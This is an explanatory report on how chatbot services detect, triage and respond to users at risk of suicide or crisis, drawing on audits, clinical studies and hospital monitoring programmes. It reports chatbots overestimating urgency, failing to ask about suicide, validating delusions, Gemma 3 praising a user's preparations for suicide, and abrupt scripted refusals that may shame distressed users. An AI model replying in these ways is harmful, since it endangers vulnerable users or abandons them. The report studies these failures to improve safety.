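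The chatbots were much worse at the middle levels. For people who needed an assessment within a week, they chose the right level only 19.6% of the time. Across all cases, 97% of their mistakes were overestimates of urgency. A company that let these chatbots assign its tiers would miss few emergencies but would fill its reviewers' queue with people who could safely wait.

Some of the cases were hard even for clinicians. Fifty clinicians rated them, and two who read the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time. Real users also seldom put every relevant fact in one 560-word message, so a chatbot would usually have to ask questions first. The study didn't test whether it would ask the right ones.

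### Danger that builds up over many messages

Companies have often tested their chatbots by sending a single dangerous message and checking the reply. Current models pass such tests easily. Stamatis and colleagues ran Ash and six general-purpose models on a standard set of plainly unsafe requests, and all seven responded appropriately almost every time.

Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that these tests miss the way harm usually develops. Some users seem to drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. A man who thinks his neighbours are watching him may get a sympathetic reply, then a question about what he has noticed, then help with listing the evidence. Each reply would pass a test on its own, but together they can make him more certain. He may also sleep less and stop seeing other people without any unsafe text appearing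 in the conversation. Morrin and colleagues therefore want researchers to score whole conversations and record when warning signs first appear.

Long conversations can also make the software less reliable. *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 49 language models and eight clinicians could identify suicidal statements. The researchers inserted 400 statements, some of them suicidal, at different points in real and synthetic therapy transcripts. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if sensitivity and positive predictive value are both high.

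The models' scores fell as the statements came later in the conversation, while the clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start and after 200 turns. Eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians' average at 200 turns. The content of the earlier conversation explained the decline better than its length did, and text designed to mislead the models lowered their scores the most. Repeating the instructions recovered most of the lost accuracy in therapy transcripts, so part of the problem is easy to fix. According to Morrin and colleagues, the August 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as conversations got longer, but the October version was more stable.

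Kalinich and colleagues' study included suicidal statements that a model could detect, so its results don't show whether a model would identify the man with the passwords, who never makes one, as at risk. Even a model that did detect the pattern might be wrong about him. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar things in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. To learn which patterns in conversations precede harm, researchers would have to link transcripts to what happened to the users afterward, with their consent.

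### Three audits with simulated users

Researchers have also built simulated users to test how chatbots respond to people whose condition is getting worse. These audits score the chatbot's replies, so they are only indirect evidence on whether software can identify users at risk. The replies still matter because they are the only protection for users the system doesn't flag.

*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) started from 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to contribute to serious harm, including suicide, psychosis and violence. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn these cases into 2,160 scenarios in which users of different ages, sexes and incomes deteriorated in stages. Four models replied to the users' messages, producing 157,054 message-reply pairs. Another model, GPT-5-mini, then judged whether each reply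 made harm more or less likely.

After the opening messages, 53% of replies were rated helpful, 37% harmful and 10% neutral. GPT-5 averaged 87% helpful replies, while a model popular for role-play averaged 26%. Models responded less well to early warning signs than to open crises. GPT-5's share of helpful replies, for example, rose from 76% at the earliest stage to 93% at the fourth. In one scenario, a user had set up automatic bill payments, written down passwords and put insurance papers in a folder for a niece, and Google's Gemma 3 praised this as practical and brave.

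The early results may look worse than they should, because the judge was given each scenario's intended ending. A friendly reply to a message expressing mild loneliness seems careless to someone who knows that a disaster follows. The judge also didn't have the earlier conversation, so it could have missed harm that came from many small encouragements. Since GPT-5 had written the users' messages in advance, a good reply couldn't change what the user said next.

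*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes SIM-VAIL, an audit in which simulated users reacted to the chatbot's replies. Each simulated user had one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, and wanted one of six things, such as reassurance or agreement with a false belief. The audit ran each of the 30 combinations three times on each of nine chatbots, for 810 conversations of up to ten turns. A language model rated how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was, from 1 to 10.

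The ratings were highest for users with psychosis or mania and rose fastest in their conversations. They also varied by chatbot: Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.02, GPT-5 scored 3.02, and Grok 4 scored highest. Companies have since replaced these models, and newer versions in the audit usually did better than older ones.

The simulated users had instructions to draw out unsafe replies, so their persistence probably caused some of the rise during a conversation. A further experiment gives better evidence that harmful replies make later replies worse. The researchers replaced the first reply rated 7 or higher with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies were about 0.4 points less concerning on average, and the difference lasted for at least five turns. A service might therefore prevent some harm by checking for early signs of escalation and correcting the chatbot's reply before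 the user sees it.

Clinicians found most of the simulated exchanges plausible, but they often disagreed about how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was. The correlation was 0.41 between two clinicians' ratings and 0.49 between a clinician's and the software's, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The software was about as reliable as another clinician, but neither was very reliable. Weilnhammer and colleagues also say that SIM-VAIL is for auditing chatbots and can't predict an individual user's risk.

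The VERA-MH benchmark covers only suicide risk. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had language models play users with different levels of risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three clinicians rated each conversation on whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, responded supportively and kept to the limits of an AI.

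Clinicians said the chatbot had failed to notice a sign of risk in 4 of 270 ratings, but that it had failed to ask whether the user was suicidal or unsafe in 144 (53%). *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes newer research with a similar pattern, in which chatbots spotted distress well but often didn't refer the user to help. A chatbot has an advantage over a model that reads health records because it can ask. If it asked the man with the passwords whether he was thinking about suicide, his answer might replace a vague suspicion with a clear sign that the software can recognise, though he could also deny it.

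The clinicians agreed with one another fairly well on this benchmark, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Automated judges agreed with the clinicians' consensus about equally well, but missed 15% to 23% of the behaviour that the clinicians considered potentially very harmful. The clinicians found the simulated users' writing only somewhat realistic. All the authors and raters work for Spring Health, a mental health company, so an outside team should repeat the test.

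### From flags to reviewer hours

The imaginary test from the first section shows how much staff time these accuracy figures could require. Its sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 99% are assumed. Among a million weekly users, it would correctly flag 1,350 of the 1,500 who show signs of suicidal planning and wrongly flag 9,985 others. If each flag took five minutes to review, the service would need about 945 hours of staff time a week, or 27 people working 35 hours each.

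A second, slower check could reduce this load. Suppose a larger model rereads every flagged user's whole conversation, keeps 90% of the correct flags and removes 90% of the false ones. Reviewers would have about 2,200 flags to check instead of 11,335, and more than half would be correct. But the second check would also remove the flags for 135 people who were at risk.

The table compares these results with what Verily's filter would do if its measured accuracy held for whole users.

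| Test, applied to a million users | Correct flags | False flags | At-risk users missed | Share of flags correct | Review hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative first check | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% | 945 |
| With the second check | 1,215 | 999 | 285 | 55% | 184 |
| Verily's filter, accuracy on simulated messages | 1,485 | 7,988 | 15 | 16% | 789 |
| Verily's filter, accuracy on NVIDIA's dataset | 1,473 | 140,789 | 27 | 1% | 11,855 |

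The filter's sensitivity is nearly the same in both of its table rows, but the lower specificity gives reviewers 15 times as much work. If a company reports only sensitivity, readers can't tell how many reviewers it needs, because that number depends on specificity.

The second check may also help less than the table suggests. If the first model wrongly flagged a song lyric, a similar model could make the same mistake. If the second check removed only half of the false flags, reviewers would still need about 517 hours. The service could show a helpline number to everyone the first check flags, and use the second check only to decide whose conversation a person reads first. This would give some protection to the 135 people whose flags the second check would otherwise discard.

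A filter's accuracy per message also differs from its accuracy per user. Suppose someone sends 50 harmless messages a week, and the filter wrongly flags 0.8% of such messages. If the errors were independent, it would flag a third of such users every week. To flag only 1% of them, it would need a specificity of about 99.98% per message. In practice, false alarms probably cluster among people who often write about dark subjects, so fewer users would be affected. Multiple messages also improve sensitivity per user, since someone in danger may give several signs and the filter needs to catch only one.

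### Checking the people nobody flagged

Reviewers can look for missed cases in a random sample of unflagged conversations, as Grow Therapy's clinicians do, but finding none can be weak evidence that few were missed. If reviewers find no cases in a sample of n people, the true rate is probably no higher than 3 ÷ n. This is the rule of three, which gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

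In the example, the first check leaves 988,665 users unflagged. Suppose reviewers spend 250 hours reading the conversations of 3,000 of them and find nobody at risk. The true rate among unflagged users could still be 1 in 1,000, which would mean that the test missed nearly 1,000 people and detected only about 58% of those at risk, instead of the assumed 90%. Even if the test works as assumed and misses 150 people, a sample of 3,000 has a 63% chance of including none of them.

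Reviewers can find more missed people by reading the conversations that came closest to being flagged. Suppose 100 of the 150 missed people are among the 20,000 users just below the threshold. A sample of 3,000 from that group would contain about 15 of them, whereas a sample of the same size from all unflagged users would usually contain one or none.

A company can also use one detector to check another. Ash has a safety classifier that runs during conversations, separate from the judge in Stamatis and colleagues' audit. Clinicians read the 344 conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not, and found 80 with real signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. If these were all the classifier had missed, a random sample of 344 conversations would have included one or two of them. Among the conversations the judge flagged, the classifier had detected at most 85% of the real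 cases.

The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of those 80 conversations. The other three involved self-harm without suicidal intent. The chatbot's replies made up for most of the classifier's mistakes, which is a good argument for having more than one safeguard.

Neither method finds people whom every detector misses. One Ash user had a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and how imminent it was, and the classifier didn't react when the user wrote only in that code. A service should therefore also review a purely random sample of conversations, as Stamatis and colleagues did with 600. They found no case in which the chatbot had failed to offer help, which by the rule of three means, with 95% confidence, a failure rate of at most 0.5%. This gives limited reassurance because only about 1% of the conversations showed signs of danger.

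### Who the errors fall on

A test can work well on average but poorly for a minority. Suppose 1,200 of the 1,500 people at risk write in English, and the test detects 95% of them but only 70% of the other 300. Its overall sensitivity is still 90%, but it misses 60 of those who write in English and 90 of the others, so a fifth of the people at risk account for 60% of the misses.

There is little evidence on how large such gaps are in practice. Nelson and colleagues tested only English messages. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites strong results for a model that detects suicidal thoughts in Portuguese, while the German crisis-line results were poor. These studies used different tasks and models, so they don't show that software works better in Portuguese than in German. A fair comparison would give the same system equivalent conversations in each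 language.

There is even less evidence on dialect. Nelson and colleagues included slang, misspellings and texting shorthand in their simulated messages, but their main results don't show whether the filter made more mistakes on messages that contained them. A filter trained mostly on standard English could miss a phrase that the user's friends would recognize as a sign of risk, or flag a harmless one.

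The evidence on age comes from simulations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the odds of a helpful reply rather than a harmful one were about 23% lower for elderly users than for other adults. The odds were 29% higher for users on low incomes than for those on high incomes. Both differences were small compared with the differences between models. GPT-5 wrote all of the scenarios, so the results may partly reflect how it portrays the troubles of old or poor people.

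Differences by type of problem are better documented. SIM-VAIL found the most concerning replies for users with psychosis or mania, and the models in Archiwaranguprok and colleagues' study handled psychosis much worse than depression. People with psychosis may not think of themselves as ill, so they are less likely to say the things a filter looks for. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2026) found that the open model OLMo 2 responded differently depending on which risk factor a user mentioned. The model also became less likely to invite further conversation as signs of suicide risk increased, although clinicians advise the opposite.

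To find such gaps in a real service, a company would need far more confirmed cases than the six in Ash's random sample. Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 at-risk conversations in each group. If 1% of conversations show signs of danger, reviewers would have to read about 13,800 random conversations for each language or age group. Using a second detector to choose the conversations would greatly reduce the reading, but if it was also weak for that group, it could miss the same people.

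## Does closer watching of high-risk people prevent harm?

Patients who move up a step in stepped care get more therapy, but chatbot users who move up a tier may only have their messages watched more closely. Services that already adjust how closely they watch people are therefore a better comparison than stepped care. Psychiatric wards do this for patients who might harm themselves, and general hospitals do it for patients who might suddenly get worse. The US Veterans Health Administration looks more closely at patients whose records suggest a high risk of suicide.

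### Psychiatric wards

Nurses on psychiatric wards observe some patients more often than others, depending on how likely staff think they are to harm themselves or others, or to leave without permission. Veale (2019), in *Against the stream*, gives the usual frequencies in England:

- general observation, once or twice in a shift
- low-level intermittent observation, once or twice an hour
- high-level intermittent observation, two to four times an hour
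- continuous or constant observation, in which one or more staff watch the patient all the time

HSSIB, which investigates safety failures in English health care, defines continuous observation as engaging with the patient as well as watching them.

*Relationship between service ecology, special observation and self-harm during acute in-patient care* (Bowers, Whittington and colleagues, 2008) compared 136 acute wards in England. For six months, nurses on each ward ended their shifts by recording self-harm and the use of observation. Self-harm occurred in 8.7% of shifts, and most of it was minor.

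Shifts with more intermittent observation had less self-harm. On a 20-bed ward, 2.4 extra uses of intermittent observation were associated with 17% lower odds of an incident. Constant observation was not associated with either more or less self-harm. For more serious self-harm, planned activities had the strongest protective association. Wards that ran about seven more sessions a week had 46% lower odds, although only 552 shifts had an incident that serious.

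The result for constant observation doesn't show that it fails, because the wards that use it may have more high-risk patients. Suppose one ward has ten patients who would each harm themselves once a month, and constant observation prevents half of the incidents. Another ward has five such patients and doesn't use it. Both wards record five incidents a month, so comparing them would show no benefit. Comparisons within a ward can even make constant observation look harmful. Lambert, Chu and colleagues (2018), in *The prevalence of constant supportive observations*, found that adverse incidents on secure wards were more frequent when patients were under constant observation than when they weren't, probably because staff used it when patients were most unwell.

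The better result for intermittent observation could also be misleading. If nurses move patients from intermittent to constant observation after an incident, shifts with self-harm will tend to have less intermittent observation, whether or not intermittent observation prevents self-harm.

Suicide figures provide some evidence that constant observation protects patients while it lasts. Flynn, Nyathi and colleagues (2017), in *Suicide by mental health in-patients under observation*, counted 113 suicides under observation in England and Wales from 2006 to 2012. Five of the patients were under constant observation, and most of the others were under intermittent observation. On the wards Bowers and colleagues studied, intermittent observation was only about four times as common as constant observation. If that ratio held nationally, suicides were perhaps five times as common under intermittent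 observation, relative to how much each type was used.

This is a crude estimate from different wards and years. HQIP's *Inpatient suicide under observation*, which summarises UK-wide figures from the same national inquiry, gives 9% as the share of patients who were supposed to be under constant observation. Using that figure would reduce the ratio to between two and three. But patients under constant observation were probably already in more danger, so either ratio may understate the protection.

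How well staff watch patients may also matter. HQIP reports that half of the deaths happened when less experienced or agency staff were doing the checks. According to the University of Manchester, which runs the inquiry, 35% happened during busy periods on the ward and 24% during staff shortages. To tell whether these conditions raise the risk, we would also need to know how common they are when nobody dies.

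Patients may also not get the observation they are supposed to have. Nation.Cymru's *New data finds around half of high-risk mental health patients* reports that in 2025, emergency departments appropriately observed only 48.6% of patients at medium or high risk of self-harm and of leaving, up from 29.1% in 2023.

Observation also has to end, and some patients die by suicide after it does. *Annual report 2026*, from the national inquiry (NCISH), found that about half of the in-patients who died by suicide between 2013 and 2023 had left the ward with staff agreement. England now requires services to follow up patients within 72 hours of discharge, but the inquiry is concerned that this requirement has "postponed rather than prevented" some deaths. Counting the day of discharge as day one, deaths in the first week after discharge were most common on days three and five in 2013–2016, and on days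 four and six in 2020–2023.

This shift could be due to chance, since the most common day in the later period had only 20 deaths. The figures also cover the whole UK, while the requirement applies only in England. There is little sign of a fall in the total. The suicide rate in the three months after discharge rose from 11.8 per 10,000 discharges in 2017 to 16.0 in 2023, although part of the rise may reflect a lower standard of proof at inquests since 2018.

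Patients' accounts suggest that what the observer does matters. In the studies reviewed in *Suicidal patients’ experiences regarding their safety during psychiatric in-patient care*, some patients considered constant observation life-saving. They valued the observer's support most. Patients who didn't get this support felt like objects, and their anxiety and symptoms got worse.

### General hospitals

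General hospitals have a more explicit system that pairs each level of monitoring with a required response. Nurses using the second version of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS2) measure a patient's breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and alertness. Each measurement scores 0 to 3 points depending on how abnormal it is, and a patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more.

Suppose a patient recovering from surgery is breathing 22 times a minute (2 points) and has a pulse of 115 (2 points), a temperature of 38.5°C (1 point) and a blood oxygen level of 94% (1 point). None of these readings is extreme, but they add up to 6 points, so nurses must check the patient every hour and call for an urgent assessment.

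| Score | Risk | Minimum monitoring | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Low | Every 12 hours | Continue routine checks |
| 1–4 | Low | Every 4–6 hours | A nurse assesses the patient and decides whether to escalate |
| 3 on any one measurement | Low to medium | Hourly | The medical team reviews the patient |
| 5–6 | Medium | Hourly | A clinician skilled in acute illness assesses the patient urgently |
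| 7 or more | High | Continuous | A team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment |

The responses and risk levels come from two 2017 documents by the Royal College of Physicians, *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* and *NEWS thresholds and triggers*. The monitoring level in the last row comes from the College's original version of the score (2012). Later guidance from the College sets a deadline of 30 minutes for assessing urgent cases and, if the patient doesn't improve, 60 minutes for a senior review. Staff should record when they escalated the case, when someone responded and how senior that person was.

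*Failure To Rescue*, a review for the US government's healthcare quality agency (AHRQ), divides rapid response systems into recognition and response. Recognition can fail before a patient has a risk score. Difonzo's 2019 review of 31 studies on how ward staff monitor patients and call for help, *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems*, found that missing measurements were one obstacle.

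Accurately identifying high-risk patients may not improve their outcomes. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a randomised trial by Bailey and colleagues of 19,116 patients in an American hospital. Software flagged patients as likely to deteriorate in both groups, but alerted the nurse manager in only one. The alerts were highly specific, but flagged patients died or went to intensive care at similar rates in both groups.

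Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017) report in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* that a British hospital had better results after it began sending warnings directly to a rapid response team. The team received 524 notifications after the change, up from 405, and more of them led to treatment with fluids, antibiotics or drugs that open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 of 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 of 2,263 (6.5%). The difference is only just statistically significant, and other things in the hospital may have changed between the two periods.

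*Predicting Patient Deterioration* also describes a before-and-after study of pager alerts on two wards. On the ward with older and sicker patients, calls to an emergency team rose and deaths fell, but the other ward showed no difference. The overall evidence is limited. The Cochrane review *Early warning systems and rapid response systems* (McGaughey, Fergusson and Van Bogaert, 2021) found only eleven studies. ILCOR, the international committee on resuscitation, considers it uncertain whether rapid response systems improve survival.

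### Veterans' care

REACH VET, a programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), uses predicted suicide risk to decide which patients clinicians should contact. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, describe how it works:

1. Each month, an algorithm estimates suicide risk from patients' health records, using their diagnoses, medication, use of services, previous suicide attempts and social characteristics.
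2. It flags the 0.1% of patients at highest risk in each of 141 local health systems. That was about 6,800 people a month in 2021, according to *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*.
3. A coordinator tells the patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's treatment.
4. The clinician contacts the patient, and they decide together what to add, such as a safety plan, more frequent contact or help with coping.

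Staff took time to adopt these steps. In March 2017, clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged patients and reached 32%. By December 2018, they tried to contact 86% and reached 61%.

Measuring the programme's effect is difficult because people flagged at their worst often improve anyway. For most outcomes, McCarthy and colleagues compared the six months before the flag with the six months after it. They then compared that change with those in patients just below the threshold and in similar groups from before the programme began. The table shows their results and later mortality figures from *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025).

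| Outcome | Estimated effect of REACH VET (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Completed outpatient appointments | 0.31 more per patient (0.06 to 0.55) |
| Outpatient mental health visits | 0.72 more per patient (−0.43 to 1.87) |
| New safety plan, among patients without a recent one | 7.7 percentage points more (5.6 to 9.7) |
| Mental health admissions | 0.08 fewer per patient (0.05 to 0.10) |
| Any recorded suicide attempt | 5 percentage points fewer (3 to 6) |
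| Suicide within 6 months | Hazard ratio 1.18 (0.83 to 1.69) |
| Suicide within 12 months | Hazard ratio 1.25 (0.94 to 1.67) |
| Suicide within 24 months | Hazard ratio 0.92 (0.68 to 1.24) |

The programme seems to have increased contact slightly and safety planning rather more. Its effect on attempts is less certain than the narrow interval suggests. During the programme, the share of flagged patients with a recorded attempt fell by 10 points, compared with 4 points for those just below the threshold. Before the programme, the falls were 7 and 3 points. The extra fall was therefore 2 points before adjustment for age and sex, and 5 points after. That is a surprisingly large change for two variables, so 2 points seems the safer estimate. But closer attention may have led staff to record more attempts, which would hide some of the benefit.

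Dent and colleagues found no effect on suicide deaths. Patients in the top 0.1% were 1.40 times as likely to die by suicide within six months as those just below the threshold before the programme, and 1.65 times as likely during it. Dividing 1.65 by 1.40 gives the hazard ratio of 1.18. But suicide is rare even in this group, so the estimates are imprecise. The interval for the 24-month estimate includes both a 32% reduction and a 24% increase.

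Dent and colleagues suggest that the programme may work less well for the people most likely to die, who tend to be older, male and physically ill. Alternatively, it may reduce deaths by too little for the study to detect.

The VA also measures how quickly staff respond when they find that a veteran is at risk. In March 2026, 96% of these veterans completed a full evaluation and support plan within 24 hours, according to the American Legion (2026). This figure doesn't measure how much harm the evaluations prevented.

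### Alerts to clinicians

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier step, whether a warning gets a clinician to ask about suicide. The randomised trial covered 596 appointments in an American medical centre's neurology clinics, all with patients whose predicted chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days was at least 2%. In half of the appointments, a warning popped up on the clinician's screen, and in the other half the clinician saw only a small notice in the patient's record.

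Clinicians decided to assess suicide risk in 42% of appointments with the pop-up and 4% with the notice, which didn't interrupt them. They recorded an assessment in only 22% and 4%, so nearly half of the decisions prompted by the pop-up led to no recorded assessment. The rate for similar patients in the same clinics a year earlier was 8%, which suggests that a warning that doesn't interrupt clinicians may achieve very little.

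The trial can't show whether the pop-up prevented harm, because neither group had any recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts in the next 30 days. The model's predictions implied about 19 attempts, so it probably overestimated the risk, or some attempts never reached the centre's records.

More frequent warnings would also take more staff time. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* found that the extra work depends on the alert threshold, how a service handles repeated alerts, and how many of the patients clinicians were already worried about. It also describes the benefit of clinicians' responses to alerts as uncertain. A larger trial may help. *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a plan to introduce a risk model in three American health systems, with different parts starting at different times.

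### Does the benefit come from the response?

| Setting | What followed the flag | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric ward, intermittent observation | A nurse checked on the patient regularly | Less self-harm, but the cause is unclear |
| Psychiatric ward, constant observation | Staff watched the patient all the time | No link with self-harm; probably fewer deaths while it lasted |
| General hospital, alert to the nurse manager | The manager received a message | No difference in deaths or intensive care |
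| General hospital, alert to a response team | The team assessed and often treated the patient | Fewer deaths after the change |
| REACH VET | A clinician reviewed care and tried to contact the patient | Fewer recorded attempts, no detectable effect on deaths |
| Neurology clinics, pop-up | The clinician got a prompt to ask about suicide | Unknown, because there were no recorded events |

The results from the two hospital alert systems fit the claim that the response matters most, as do studies of progress feedback in therapy, where alerts worked better when clinicians also got guidance on what to do. But the hospital that alerted its nurse manager ran a randomised trial, while the one that alerted a response team compared two periods. If the second hospital was improving anyway, the same contrast could appear even if neither system worked. A fair test would randomly assign flagged patients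 to an alert alone or to an alert that brings a response team.

Constant observation is a partial exception, because watching and responding are hard to separate when a nurse is close enough to step in. Adding a response doesn't guarantee fewer deaths, as REACH VET shows.

The share of harm that flagging prevents is roughly the share of people in danger whom the system flags, times the share of those people whom staff reach, times the share of harm that help prevents among those reached. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, the model missed 98.1% of the patients who died by suicide. If staff reached 61% of the other 1.9% and prevented half of the deaths among those they reached, the programme would prevent about 0.6% of suicides among VA patients, or roughly 14 of the 2,429 in 2021.

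Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a newer version of the model that uses 650 predictors. Better prediction could help clinicians contact more people in time, but it won't make the help they offer more effective.

### What holds for a chatbot

The evidence that constant observation prevents deaths is the hardest to apply to a chatbot. A nurse can see that a patient is in danger and step in within seconds, but a reviewer may read a message an hour after the user sent it and cannot physically intervene. Even if reviewers read every message as it arrived, they could not see what the user did after sending the last one.

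NEWS2 also depends on measurements that nurses take on a schedule, whether or not the patient complains, while a chatbot usually has only what the user chooses to write. A nurse can go and look for a patient who is missing from the ward, but a chatbot company can't tell whether a silent user is asleep, busy or in danger.

REACH VET is a closer comparison to a chatbot service, because its clinicians also have to contact people who are somewhere else. The clinicians have patients' records and existing relationships with them, while a chatbot company may have only an email address. Even so, the clinicians failed to reach 29% of the people they tried to contact in December 2018.

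*Suicide risk and REDCap* describes an even closer parallel from two research studies whose participants filled in questionnaires remotely. Answers above a set threshold triggered an alert, and a licensed mental health provider from the research team contacted the person. A company could add a similar questionnaire and alert to a chatbot fairly cheaply, but it would still need qualified people to respond and a reliable way to reach the user.

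Companies could more easily adopt NEWS2's practice of assigning a responder and a deadline to every tier. OpenAI already aims to review possible Trusted Contact alerts in under an hour, and the friend or relative who gets an alert may be able to reach the user in person. But the one-hour target covers only the company's review, not the time until someone speaks to the user.

A chatbot has one advantage over an alert in a clinician's inbox because it is already talking to the person. It can ask about suicide immediately, help them follow a safety plan and keep them company until someone arrives. Ward patients valued this kind of support from their observers, but that doesn't show that support from software would prevent a suicide attempt.

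A large company could test this by randomly assigning flagged users to one of two forms of help, such as a helpline number or an immediate offer to chat with a trained counsellor. Dent and colleagues estimate that a trial would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference in suicides over a year. If OpenAI's estimate is right, nearly that many ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a single week. It would be harder for the company to learn what happened to these users afterwards than to find enough of them.

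## How monitoring and interruption affect users

Moving someone to a higher tier can also make them less safe. A user who learns that a stranger may read their messages might stop mentioning suicide, and the software could then miss the risk. Pausing the chat might cut off their only support that night, and calling a relative might reveal something they had good reason to hide. A service has to weigh these harms when it decides how sure it must be that a user is at risk before it acts.

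### Whether people say less

Many people in distress fear what will happen if they ask for help. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, studied Koko, an app on which people post about their troubles and other users reply. The app showed crisis services to users who seemed to be in danger. Among those who said they were unlikely to use the services, 42.5% said one reason was that they didn't want the police called. The researchers also cite a study in which about 40% of suicidal callers to crisis lines said fear of hospitalisation was a barrier to getting help.

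Some people also say less after a bad experience. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a mental health professional says that when she has to report that clients are suicidal, many feel she has broken their trust, and some decide to tell her nothing more so that she can't call the police again.

These findings show that people fear being reported, but not how much less they say when someone is monitoring them. A company could measure this by randomly assigning users to one of two levels of monitoring, telling each group truthfully which level applies, and comparing how many in each mention suicidal thoughts.

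Even a modest drop in disclosure would matter. Suppose a stricter response, such as an automatic call to a relative, leads a fifth of at-risk users to stop mentioning suicide. The service then reaches 80 people for every 100 it reached before, so the stricter response must help each of them 25% more (1 ÷ 0.8) to do as much good overall. This assumes the other 20 lose only the service's help, but they may also lose the relief of talking about suicide.

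### What people at risk want from a chatbot

In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. Of these, 51.5% had had suicidal thoughts in the past year, 10.4% had stayed in a psychiatric hospital, and 71.3% were in therapy or on psychiatric medication.

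Participants most often turned to AI because they didn't want to burden or worry another person (62.4%), and 53.0% feared being judged or misunderstood. Only about 30% said professional help cost too much, and a similar share said it wasn't available soon enough. The list offered more personal reasons than practical ones, which may have affected the result. Still, 21.3% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant's husband had Alzheimer's disease, and nobody would have been available to look after him if the participant had gone into hospital.

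Participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations as the most important quality in a chatbot, followed by openness about the limits of privacy. Warmth ranked last of the seven qualities but still averaged 3.99 out of 5.

They also ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. The favourite was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. They were split on immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

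Varadarajan and colleagues turned these rankings into a score from −3 to 3, where a positive number means someone prefers crisis resources or a handoff over replies that continue the conversation. The average was 1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among people with them, and 0.07 among people with two or more signs of high risk. The researchers conclude that people want escalation less as their own risk rises. But the highest-risk group's score near zero means it had no overall preference, not that it opposed human help. The question was also hypothetical, so people might choose differently in a real crisis.

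### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. According to Michigan Public, she had confided in ChatGPT for months and had instructed it to act as a therapist called Harry. Her real therapist didn't know she was suicidal. Her parents learned about the conversations months after her death, when her best friend found them on her laptop.

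Sophie's mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, thinks that without the chatbot, Sophie would have shown more of her distress to the people around her. ChatGPT advised Sophie to seek professional help and gave her the number of the 988 crisis line, but it couldn't alert anyone. An alert would have reached her parents, who wanted to help. Sophie had moved in with them, and her father is a psychologist who studies depression.

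Tangermann's *Woman Kills Herself After Talking to OpenAI's AI Therapist* quotes Reiley's essay about her daughter, Sophie, which suggests that Sophie may have kept her darkest thoughts from her therapist because she feared being committed to hospital. For the same reason, she might not have confided in ChatGPT if it could have raised an alarm.

Her parents might also have learned little from an alert. In a passage of the essay reposted on Up@dawn 2.0 (2025), Reiley writes that Sophie told them in December that she was suicidal but assured them that they didn't have to worry. They knew she was in some danger, but not how serious it was. A brief notice like Trusted Contact's, which leaves out the conversation, might not have made that clear, though an earlier one could have prompted them to ask more questions.

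The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who read the conversations for NPR, thinks ChatGPT should have asked Sophie why she didn't want to tell her therapist and helped her find a way to do it. This would have left the decision to Sophie and required no report to anyone, though nobody can know whether it would have saved her.

### When a chatbot stops the conversation

A distressed user who has been confiding in a sympathetic chatbot may suddenly get a scripted message saying that it can't continue. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, call the resulting damage "abrupt refusal secondary harm". They argue that the user may feel rejected or ashamed and become less willing to seek help again, much as a patient might if a therapist ended treatment without warning. Their article is a viewpoint that illustrates the idea with one anonymised social media post and offers no data on how common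 the harm is.

Ni and Yang propose a gentler ending, which they present as a hypothesis for others to test. The chatbot would explain its limits before any crisis. If it later had to stop, it would acknowledge the user's distress, explain the rule in plain language, offer at least two safe options and help plan the next step.

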